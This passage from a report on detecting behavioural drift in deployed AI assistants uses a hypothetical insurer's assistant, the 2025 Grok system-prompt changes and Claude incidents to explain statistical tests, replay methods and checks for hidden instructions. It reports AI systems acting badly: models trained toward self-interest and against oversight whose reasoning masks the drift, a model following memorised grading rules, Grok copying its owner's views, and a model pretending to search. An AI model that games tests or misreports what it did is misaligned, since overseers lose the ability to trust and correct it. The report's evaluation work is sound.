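Kaplan then compared each copy's answer to a probe with the all-correct copy's answer to the same probe. Some probes tempt every model more than others, and this pairing keeps those differences from adding noise. Paraphrases of a stem tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treated the stem, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. The similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so treating paraphrases as independent would have made some results look far more precise than they were. For the same reason, the consumer group would learn less from rewording one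 pair of insurance quotes a hundred times than from writing more pairs.

### The smallest change a test can find

Kaplan calculates the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors at the customary 80% power. A tester using the usual 5% significance level reports a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that size, the measurement would fall short about half the time. The true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of measurements to exceed 1.96, which brings the total to 2.8.

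The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, n. If s is the typical variation from stem to stem, then

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × s ÷ √n.

Halving the smallest drift a test can detect takes four times as many stems, because that drift is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of stems. With 30 stems, Kaplan's test could detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with its reasoning on. Detecting a drift of 1.5 points would take 120 stems.

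The smallest drift that the same 30 stems could detect was 6.5 to 11 points in Llama and in Qwen with its reasoning off. Qwen with reasoning gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little, while Llama gave it about 63% of the time, so its answers varied much more by chance. If the smallest detectable drift is 10.8 points, the worst of these figures, detecting a 5-point drift would take 30 × (10.8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 140 stems. Most of the noise in the comparisons that Kaplan analysed came from the randomness of the tested models, and only 2% to 16% came from the scoring model, so a better scorer would hardly help.

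Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. If the insurer's assistant began to mislead one customer in 200, a few hundred probes would probably not show it.

### The same model with its reasoning off

The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, compared with the copy trained only on correct advice.

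| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With its reasoning on, the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful data looked almost the same as the copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a fall of 30.4 points. The copy trained on harmful data also gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2% with it on.

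Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity, using other researchers' software. The reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful copy, so the training had clearly changed the model, even though the answers it gave after reasoning didn't show it. A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift at 75% from 20.9 points to 4.7.

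The reason isn't settled. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mostly have changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. Qwen did not seem to be reaching selfish conclusions and then hiding them, because its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

A deployer can change this setting without changing the model. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, because long waits made the program appear frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, most users kept the new default, and the company reversed it on April 7 after complaints. That change affected quality rather than purpose, but if the insurer had fine-tuned its assistant on sales transcripts and later switched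 off reasoning to save money, a preference that had been in the weights for months might suddenly appear in the assistant's answers.

The remedy is to test every combination of available settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If the assistant can run with reasoning on or off, on a website or in an app, and for new or existing customers, there are eight combinations. Running 180 probes twice in each produces 2,880 answers. The group also needs an archived baseline for each combination. In addition, the insurer may not let customers choose or even see the reasoning setting.

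### What "no significant change" rules out

Suppose 30 of the group's 100 archived answers recommend the house policy, and 33 of its 100 new ones do. The 3-point difference is far from statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +14 points. The assistant's true rate could have risen by nearly 14 points, so it would be wrong to report that nothing had changed.

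An equivalence bound is a limit on how large an undetected change could be. Kaplan defines it as the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, which is 14 points in the group's case. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because the tester separately tests whether the change is too far up and whether it is too far down, each at the 5% level. Statisticians call this the two one-sided tests procedure. The tester should decide beforehand how large a change would matter. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), set this threshold at 0.3 points on a rating scale and treated two versions as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within that distance of zero.

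For Qwen at 75% harmful data with reasoning on, the drift was not significant and the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound on any fall was 2.9 points. At 25% with reasoning off, the measured drift of −4.7 points was also not significant, but the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so a fall of 9 points can't be ruled out. The larger falls at higher percentages of harmful data suggest that some of the measured drift was real.

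A tight bound applies only to the setting tested. The 2.9-point result is accurate for Qwen with reasoning, but it is badly misleading if applied to the same weights without reasoning. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers, and the result does not account for this error.

### A single score for everything

Before the main study, Kaplan ran a broader set of questions covering seven subjects, including flattery and honesty about mistakes. Fine-tuning only on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, though the second drop was only borderline significant.

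Averaging hides such changes because each subject counts for only part of the total. An 18-point fall in one of seven equally weighted subjects lowers the average by 2.6 points if the others stay the same, and a rise in another subject can cancel that fall. If the insurer's assistant began to favour the insurer's own policy only for home insurance, a score covering home, car, travel, pet and life insurance might barely change.

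Reporting each subject separately solves this, but each result then rests on fewer questions, and making more comparisons produces more false positives. Analysts may also single out whichever subject moved most. Kaplan chose two subjects this way, then wrote new question stems for them and measured again. The fall in self-interest shrank from 18 points to 12, as one would expect if chance had exaggerated the first figure.

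Kaplan's results come from deliberately fine-tuning two small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on medical and financial advice. Kaplan did not test updates by a provider, larger commercial models or drift that a model hides on purpose. The consumer group therefore can't use these figures to judge how sensitive its own test is. To measure that, it would have to run its probes twice on the same day and calculate its own standard error.

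### Changes that reach only some users

Tests can also miss a change entirely, as happened with Anthropic's programming assistant. On March 26, the company released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. Short test sessions would never have triggered the bug. On April 16, Anthropic also added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. The line had passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

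These changes and the lower reasoning effort affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The company's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. None of the changes affected the API, so an outsider testing the model through it would have found nothing wrong.

A change of purpose could also affect only some customers. Suppose the insurer instructs its assistant to push the house policy on one customer in ten, and the share of answers recommending it to those customers rises from 30% to 45%. The overall share rises by only 1.5 points. Detecting a 15-point rise with 80% power takes about 160 old and 160 new answers, but detecting a 1.5-point rise takes about 15,000 of each. If the insurer chose the affected accounts at random, a tester with a single account would have a 90% chance of never seeing the change.

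Testing different kinds of customer separately is more efficient, if the tester can guess which kinds matter. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, even when a strong model scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same amount of scoring.

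Some changes appear only in long conversations. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and found that they referred troubled users to outside help about equally often over 20 turns. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. An average would show almost no difference between the models, and a single-message probe would miss how their responses change as the conversation continues. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages declaring romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations.

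Long tests take a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy each message into the ChatGPT website by hand, for 28 conversations of 20 turns each. A consumer group could probably run a few dozen such conversations, and a sample that small would reveal only large changes.

### Leaked and outdated questions

If the consumer group publishes its probes, they may end up in the training data of the next model that the insurer uses. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that this had happened to several public tests of ability. After answering one question from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four with their official solutions and a typing error from the original. The researchers eventually extracted 96% of the problems this way. When they gave no credit for leaked questions across 20 tests, the model's average score fell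 from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. The drop somewhat overstates the effect of the leaks, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway.

Leaks usually make a system look more capable, but they could also make a changed system look unchanged. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which the model Kimi K3.1 had apparently learned the hidden grading rules of a public test. It kept following one of those rules even after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it. An assistant that had learned the right answers to published conflict probes might similarly keep giving them while steering real customers to the house policy.

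The usual remedy is to hold some questions back. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, divides 1,670 questions into a public set, a private test of 500 and a reserve of 672 that will replace the private test if it leaks. A model that scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public set.

Detecting drift this way takes more work, because the consumer group also has to ask the assistant its reserve questions at the start and store the answers for later comparison. This records the questions in the insurer's logs, so a reserve can be secret from the public but not entirely from the deployer.

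Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five routes by which answers can reach a model, and argue that holding questions back blocks only one, the leak of the questions. The model may have learned the document that the tester used to write the question, or learned of a later event that settled the answer. It may have seen so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern. A model with tools may look up the answer during the test. Keeping the probes private won't help much if they all present two quotes with a $300 difference. Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names, numbers and irrelevant details in ways chosen before scoring, then reporting results for both the original and altered questions.

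Private questions also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used tests of factual knowledge and found outdated answers in a considerable share of the questions, so a model with current knowledge could lose marks for being right. The group's probes contain their own prices, which helps, but an insurer may merge with a rival or the law may change the minimum cover. The assistant might then recommend a different policy for a good reason, or keep recommending the old one when it no longer suits the customer. Someone who knows the market has to recheck the answers before each round. Replacing a probe breaks the comparison with the archive, so the group should use both versions for a while before dropping the old one.

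### When the scorer changes

Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so testers often use a language model to score them. If that model changes between two rounds, it can produce false signs of drift or hide real drift. Suppose the assistant steered customers in 30% of its archived answers and the scorer recognised 95% of those cases, giving a measured rate of 28.5%. A year later the assistant steers customers in 41% of its answers, but an updated scorer recognises only 70% of them. The measured rate is 28.7%, so the testers conclude that the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

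Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three scoring models the same research proposals to rate. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Gemma was stricter on specially constructed examples, but not clearly stricter on ordinary proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It could still list defects and write comments specific to each proposal, so a tester who read only the comments would not have noticed that the scores barely varied.

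The right response depends on what has changed. If all the scores have moved by the same amount, the tester can adjust for it. If the order of the answers has changed, the tester has to score everything again, because adjustment can't restore the order. If nearly all the scores are identical, the new scorer is useless for that task. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 trial calls to distinguish these cases before using a new version.

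Human scorers' standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that people had become harder to please. It analysed votes from people who compared pairs of answers and could reject both as bad. The share of these rejections rose significantly for 17 of 18 unchanged models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models reduced this to 0.19 points.

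A consumer group that has kept the full answers can have one scorer rate the old and new ones together. Any fixed error then largely cancels out, unless the scorer can't detect the change at all. Kaplan did something similar: he kept every answer and later rescored many of them with a second model. The group has to rescore the answers whenever the scorer changes, but this is a modest amount of work for a few thousand answers.

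A company that scores its product continuously would find this impractical. Yitao Li suggests keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, and regularly having the current scorer rate them again. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so if their scores change, the scorer has changed. The method correctly identified the scorer as the cause in all 60 runs with a new model version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter scoring prompt. It cost about 64% as much as having the strongest scorer rate every answer, not counting the work of having people score the fixed set.

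### Tests that look like tests

A system may also behave differently when a question looks like a test, so the results may not describe what real users get. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance 1, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

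Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently in one. Kaplan looked for an effect on behaviour. Two models rated Kaplan's probes as very test-like, 6 out of 7 on average, but the most test-like stems about self-interest drifted no more or less than the others. This is mildly reassuring about accidental drift, but it offers little evidence about a system that training or a company has made sensitive to tests.

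The best remedy is to use real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of the conversations with new replies.

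The method also predicted behaviour fairly well. When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Some of its errors were large, though. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, while acting as though it had run a search, 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

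OpenAI had about 1.3 million conversations from users who allowed it to use their data. Outsiders have much less, and public conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave weaker predictions, off by an average factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The UK's AI Security Institute used records of its own staff's work with Claude Code as its sample of real use, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Privacy can limit even the company that runs the service. Anthropic's tests missed an earlier decline in quality, and its engineers struggled to investigate it because internal rules restricted their access to users' conversations, according to the company's explanation quoted in Willison (2025).

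The consumer group could ask its members to donate their past conversations with the insurer's assistant. These contain the old system's answers, so the group could send the same messages to the current system and compare the replies. It would need the members' consent and would have to remove names, addresses and medical details without changing what a good recommendation would be. People who volunteer may not be typical customers, and the prices they discussed may be out of date. A few hundred conversations would be far too few to reveal a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

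## How can a change be traced to the deployer's layer?

Suppose the group's conflict probes show that the insurer's assistant recommends the house policy in 45% of its answers, up from 30% a year ago. The most direct way to find out whether the insurer's instructions caused the rise is to replay the probes with the old instructions and everything else unchanged. Journalists did this in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and runs on the social network X.

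### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and reversed the change. On May 14, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, but didn't name the person. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Someone also deleted many of Grok's replies, so anyone who hadn't saved them lost part of the baseline.

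xAI changed the prompt again in early July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new version told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. The version from two months earlier had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media.

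Soon afterwards Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 had changed code upstream of the bot. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update had added an outdated instruction to the system prompt, and that xAI did not blame the underlying model. The company temporarily withdrew the early July prompt, issued new instructions on July 11, and on July 15 returned to a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

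The timing of some changes suggests that xAI made them. WUSF (2025) reported that after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates". But this sequence doesn't show which part of the system xAI altered.

New York Times reporters used Grok's API to test system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, asking 41 political questions written by NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, on one question, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents" when given the July 6 prompt.

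By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These counts are only modest evidence of an overall shift. If 22 answers had moved right and 14 left, for example, 36 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. The evidence on individual questions is probably stronger, because the Times examined thousands of answers, which suggests it asked each question many times.

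The Times also asked the same questions of a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, which is further evidence that the instructions caused the slant.

### What a replay can and cannot reproduce

The reporters changed only the prompt, so any systematic difference between the answers came from the prompt, as long as the model behind the API stayed the same during their test. Saved posts from May and July could not have shown this, because by mid-July xAI was also adjusting a new model, Grok 4, and comparing the posts might have mixed the effects of the model and the prompt.

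However, a replay may not recreate what users saw. If the old model is no longer available, the investigator can only test the old instructions on the current one. Search results also change. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quotes the company's account of two faults in Grok 4. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with theirs. In a replay months later, the same searches would return different results, and Grok would perhaps give different answers.

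The second fault also makes it harder to identify the cause of a change. According to xAI, Grok had inferred that it should check its maker's views, even though an answer that copies the owner's opinions looks like the result of an instruction to do so. xAI then added an instruction telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

The record of old prompts may also be incomplete. xAI keeps a public collection of prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. Willison, a software developer who follows such releases, noticed that the collection's history was missing one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts. The line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI was updating the collection by hand. Anyone who replayed the published prompt for that day would have left out an instruction that xAI itself considered important.

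Even the company that runs a system can fail to recreate its behaviour. In 2026, when Anthropic investigated the bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning, two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

xAI was both developer and deployer, so whether the model or the prompt had changed, the same company was responsible for it. With the insurer's assistant, the answer decides which company to blame. The consumer group also can't run this test, because the insurer hasn't published its prompts. A regulator or a court might obtain them. Even then, a replay would show what the instructions did to the answers, but not who wrote them or why.

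### Subtracting the model's own change

The group can still use a concurrent control. Each time it sends its probes to the insurer's product, it also sends them to the underlying model without the insurer's layers. If both change by the same amount, the change probably came from the model. If the product changes more, the extra change may come from the insurer.

| | A year ago | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
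| Insurer's product | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Model without the insurer's layers | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

Subtracting one change from the other gives

(45 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 5 points.

Economists call this a difference in differences. Here it suggests that the new model accounts for most of the rise and the insurer's layers for 5 points at most, but the estimate is very uncertain. With 100 answers behind each of the four percentages, its standard error is

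√((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 100) ≈ 0.095.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 19 points, so the insurer's contribution could be anywhere from −14 to +24 points. The group would need about 1,400 answers in each cell for the interval around a 5-point estimate to exclude zero. Even then, it would miss a true 5-point effect about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, it would need roughly 2,850 answers per cell.

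If the group archived only 100 answers from the product and 100 from the model, the margin can't fall below about 13 points, however many new answers it collects. If the developer still offered the old version of the model, the group could collect as many old-model answers as it wanted. The product's 100 archived answers would then be the only limit, and the margin could fall to about 9 points, which is still too wide to detect a 5-point effect.

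The subtraction uses four noisy percentages instead of two, and the extra noise can hide a change that was visible before. If the model had stayed at exactly 30%, the estimate would be the full 15 points, but the margin of error would be about 18 points. The group would then have statistically significant evidence that the product had changed, but not that the insurer had changed it.

The group also has to know which model the insurer uses and whether the insurer has switched models. Switching from one developer's model to another's is the insurer's decision, even if it chose the new model only because it was cheaper. An API may also not provide a bare model, since the developer can add its own instructions.

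### When the layers interact

The subtraction works only if the new model changes the product's answers by the same amount as it changes the answers without the insurer's layers, which it easily might not. Suppose the insurer's prompt has always included an instruction to favour the house policy, which the old model mostly ignored. A new model that follows instructions more closely might raise the product's rate from 30% to 45% while the rate without the prompt stays at 30%. The subtraction would then attribute all 15 points to a change in the insurer's layers, although the insurer hadn't changed them. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests, some models followed the same sales suggestion far more often than others, which suggests that this scenario is realistic.

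An investigator with access to the insurer's old and new instructions, and to both models, can run all four combinations. The results might look like this:

| Share recommending the house policy | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 32% |
| New model | 38% | 45% |

The new instructions add 2 points with the old model but 7 with the new one. The new model adds 8 points with the old instructions. The separate effects, 2 and 8, explain 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 appear only when the new model and the new instructions run together. No calculation can divide those 5 points fairly between the developer and the insurer, so the investigator should report all four figures.

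Instructions can also interact. According to Anthropic, the length limit in Claude Code's prompt caused the problem "in combination with other prompt changes". Anthropic's engineers traced it by removing lines from the prompt to see what each did. This method can fail if two lines have the same effect. If one line tells the insurer's assistant to mention the house policy first and another tells it to lead with the insurer's own products, removing either alone may change nothing.

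Changes in percentages are also harder to compare when the product and the model start from different levels. Suppose the rate of house recommendations rises from 10% to 20% for the model and from 50% to 65% for the product. The product has changed more in percentage points, by 15 against 10. But it has changed less in odds, which have multiplied by about 1.86 for the product and 2.25 for the model. The group should decide which scale to use before it sees the results.

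### Tool choices and text

An investigator who can't see the deployer's instructions can run two tests that respond to different layers. Text comparisons such as Model Equality Testing are very sensitive to added instructions, so they are poor at showing whether the underlying model has changed. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares which tools models choose.

One test gives a model a request to schedule a meeting and several tools that do the same job under different names, such as "create_event", "schedule_meeting" and "book_calendar_event". The tools' descriptions match closely and their order changes at random, so a consistent preference for one name probably comes from training. The test uses 20 requests like this, sends each one 50 times, and records the share of calls that goes to each tool. It then adds up the squared differences between these shares and those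 from a trusted copy of the model, and applies a permutation test to the total. The 1,000 requests cost well under $1. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models with public weights, and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself.

To test whether instructions would affect the result, the researchers added a system message to five small models. The message was a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the weights did not change, any alarm about a different model was false. The tool test raised one false alarm in 15 trials (7%), compared with ten for Model Equality Testing (67%) and eight for Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test (53%). The single space alone set off Model Equality Testing for three of the five models.

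With only 15 trials, one alarm is compatible with a true rate as high as about 32%. Longer instructions can also affect which tools a model chooses. When the researchers added the kind of prompt that manages an agent's tool calls, the tool test raised false alarms for two of six models.

Added text is a practical concern because companies that host models often change what the model receives. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter by comparing the number of input tokens each one reported with the number that the model's official chat template would produce. A chat template is the standard formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. The numbers differed on 44% of the endpoints. Some of these endpoints sent less text than the template would, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean hidden instructions. Nine endpoints consistently added tokens, but five of those added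 only one, which is too few for a meaningful instruction. The largest addition was 25 tokens.

Token counts could be useful in the insurer's case too. If the archive shows that a question used 400 input tokens last year and the identical question now uses 425, the input now has extra text or a different format. The count is easy to save, although a customer using the website probably wouldn't see it.

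When the text test and the tool test disagree, the disagreement suggests where to look.

| Text test | Tool test | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No change | Instructions, chat template, filters or retrieved documents |
| Change | Change | A different or fine-tuned model, or instructions strong enough to alter tool choices |
| No change | Change | The tools or the software that manages them |
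| No change | No change | Nowhere yet, though both tests may have missed a small change |

Results from nine live endpoints mostly fit this pattern. Model Equality Testing reported a difference on all five endpoints that were adding tokens, while the tool test reported one only on the endpoint with 25 extra tokens. But on a Qwen3-8B endpoint with a normal token count, both text tests reported a difference and the tool test did not. The companies don't disclose what they run, so nobody can check which test was right. The tool test may also report no difference because it is less sensitive to some changes in the model. For example, it missed one of two models compressed to 4 bits, while both text tests detected the two.

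Suppose the insurer's assistant now favours the house policy, and the text it writes has changed but its tool choices haven't. This would make a new model less likely and point towards changed instructions or retrieved documents. These are often the insurer's, but the developer or a reseller could also have added instructions. A change in tool choices wouldn't rule out the insurer, because fine-tuning can cause one. A test of tool choices could distinguish the Hermes models, which are fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, from the originals, even though their tool preferences remained fairly close. To run this test, the investigator needs to offer the assistant a choice of tools, which a customer on the insurer's website can't do.

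### One model name, two routes

The concurrent control works only if the group and the insurer reach the same served model, and a shared name doesn't guarantee that. In June 2026, an experimenter sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview through two routes at once, Google's API and OpenRouter. By the median grade from eleven language models, it complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. The system prompt urged the model to comply and labelled the conversations as training data, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

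Both halves of the test gave about 19% when sent through OpenRouter, so the experimenter's software wasn't creating the gap. Switching off Google's adjustable safety filters made little difference, which suggests they weren't the cause. OpenRouter also let the experimenter choose between two routes labelled as different Google services. Both reported the same dated version of the model, but on a stricter measure, the model complied with 27% of requests through one route and 2% through the other. That measure counted only answers with an explicit mark of acceptance, so it missed compliant answers without the mark, and the exact ratio is unreliable.

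On the stricter measure, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days while the version string stayed the same. That 38-point fall is far larger than chance would produce with 100 requests. However, the experimenter collected only one answer per request on each date, so it is uncertain how compliance declined between the first and last readings. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped, even though compliance was 57% both times.

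The experimenter presents this as proof that such a gap can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The test covered one model, one reseller and one kind of request. OpenRouter labelled the two routes itself and may have passed different settings to each. The results therefore can't show whether the weights, hidden instructions or configuration differed, though the experimenter leans towards instructions or policy as the cause.

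That suspicion comes partly from the reasons the model gave for refusing. Through Google's API, it cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule in 73% of its refusals, although the experimenter's prompt contained no such rule. It never cited the rule on one of OpenRouter's routes. A hidden layer may have supplied the rule, or the model may have made it up. The same doubt arose in May 2025, when Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of its altered prompt. Platformer warned that chatbots can invent such text. If the insurer's assistant says it has been told to sell house policies, the group has a reason to ask for the prompt but little evidence of what it contains.

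The group's subtraction would be misleading if one route's behaviour shifted during the year. If the insurer bought its model through that route and the group used a stable one, the group would wrongly attribute the shift to the insurer. A constant difference between the routes would cancel out, because it would be present both a year ago and now. The group should use the insurer's route if it can find out which one that is. Otherwise, it can test several routes and see how much they differ.

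### Checking a prompt against old answers

An investigator might obtain a prompt from a leak, or the insurer might hand over the one it says it used last year. The archived answers can help check whether the prompt is genuine. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) devised a suitable method in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, though they designed it to catch companies that copy a rival's prompt.

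The method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages three answers to each question. It then measures how closely the suspect's averages resemble those of the original prompt. Answers to the same question tend to be similar whatever the prompt, so the method subtracts a baseline from an unrelated prompt in the same field:

gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated).

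If the gap is above zero on most of about 25 questions, the suspect is probably using the original prompt or a paraphrase of it.

The researchers tested this on 288,000 answers from four models. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the answers on average, ranging from 42.9% on mathematics problems to 1.7% on a general-knowledge test where most questions have one standard answer. When both prompts ran on the same model, a copied prompt scored higher than an unrelated one 87.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across different models this fell to 72.5%, so the insurer's investigator would want the model the insurer used last year.

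The method is less reliable when the model's answers are short. On a task where the model classifies how two sentences relate, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut accuracy from 97.8% to 54.7%, barely better than guessing. An answer that consists of a policy's name provides just as little information. Open-ended questions should be more useful, especially those the model answers very differently under the original prompt than under unrelated ones. Choosing questions this way raised accuracy on the general-knowledge test from 87.8% to 98.0%.

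A more serious problem in the insurer's case is that the method counts a paraphrased prompt as a match. That helps someone looking for a stolen prompt, but the dispute with the insurer may be about a single sentence. If the insurer removed "mention our policy first" before handing over its prompt, the edited version might match the archived answers almost as well as the real one.

The investigator should therefore also run the conflict probes on the same model with the prompt that the insurer says is in use today. If this setup recommends the house policy 31% of the time and the live product does so 45% of the time, with enough answers to rule out chance, that would be good evidence that the insurer's account is incomplete. The missing part could be a deleted line, a retrieved document or a tool that lists the house policy first, but the test wouldn't identify which.

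### Faults that nobody intended

A change may also come from a fault in the developer's infrastructure. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three causes. An error in routing requests affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips corrupted the output of three models for between four days and just over a week. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

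Many users suspected a deliberate cut in quality to save money, as they had with GPT-4 in 2023. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, denies that the company ever intentionally lowers quality because of demand. The details support this, since an attempt to save money would be unlikely to produce three separate faults with different symptoms. The faults were also hard to trace. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the faults appeared at different rates on each, so users' reports didn't point to any single cause. The company's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to an Anthropic explanation that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*.

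If the insurer's assistant had been running on Sonnet 4, its answers could have become worse that month even if the insurer had changed nothing. But a fault on this scale would be a poor explanation for a rise from 30% to 45%. Even if all of the affected 16% of answers had recommended the house policy, the total would have reached only about 41%. If those answers had picked between two policies at random, it would have been about 33%. The total could have exceeded these figures only if an unusually large share of the insurer's requests had gone to the faulty servers.

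A concurrent control would help here, because the 2025 faults affected Anthropic's API as well as its own products. The insurer's system and the group's control would both have become worse, though not necessarily by the same amount. The insurer's requests might have gone to Google's chips while the group's went to Nvidia's, and the subtraction would then have attributed part of the fault to the insurer. In the Claude Code case of 2026, the same comparison would have pointed to the product, because the API still worked normally.

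The group can reduce this risk by spreading its tests over several weeks and checking the developer's incident reports. According to Anthropic's record, the problems with Sonnet 4 occurred between August 5 and September 5. If the assistant still favoured the house policy in October, those faults could not be the reason.

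## What do financial records preserve about a system's purpose?

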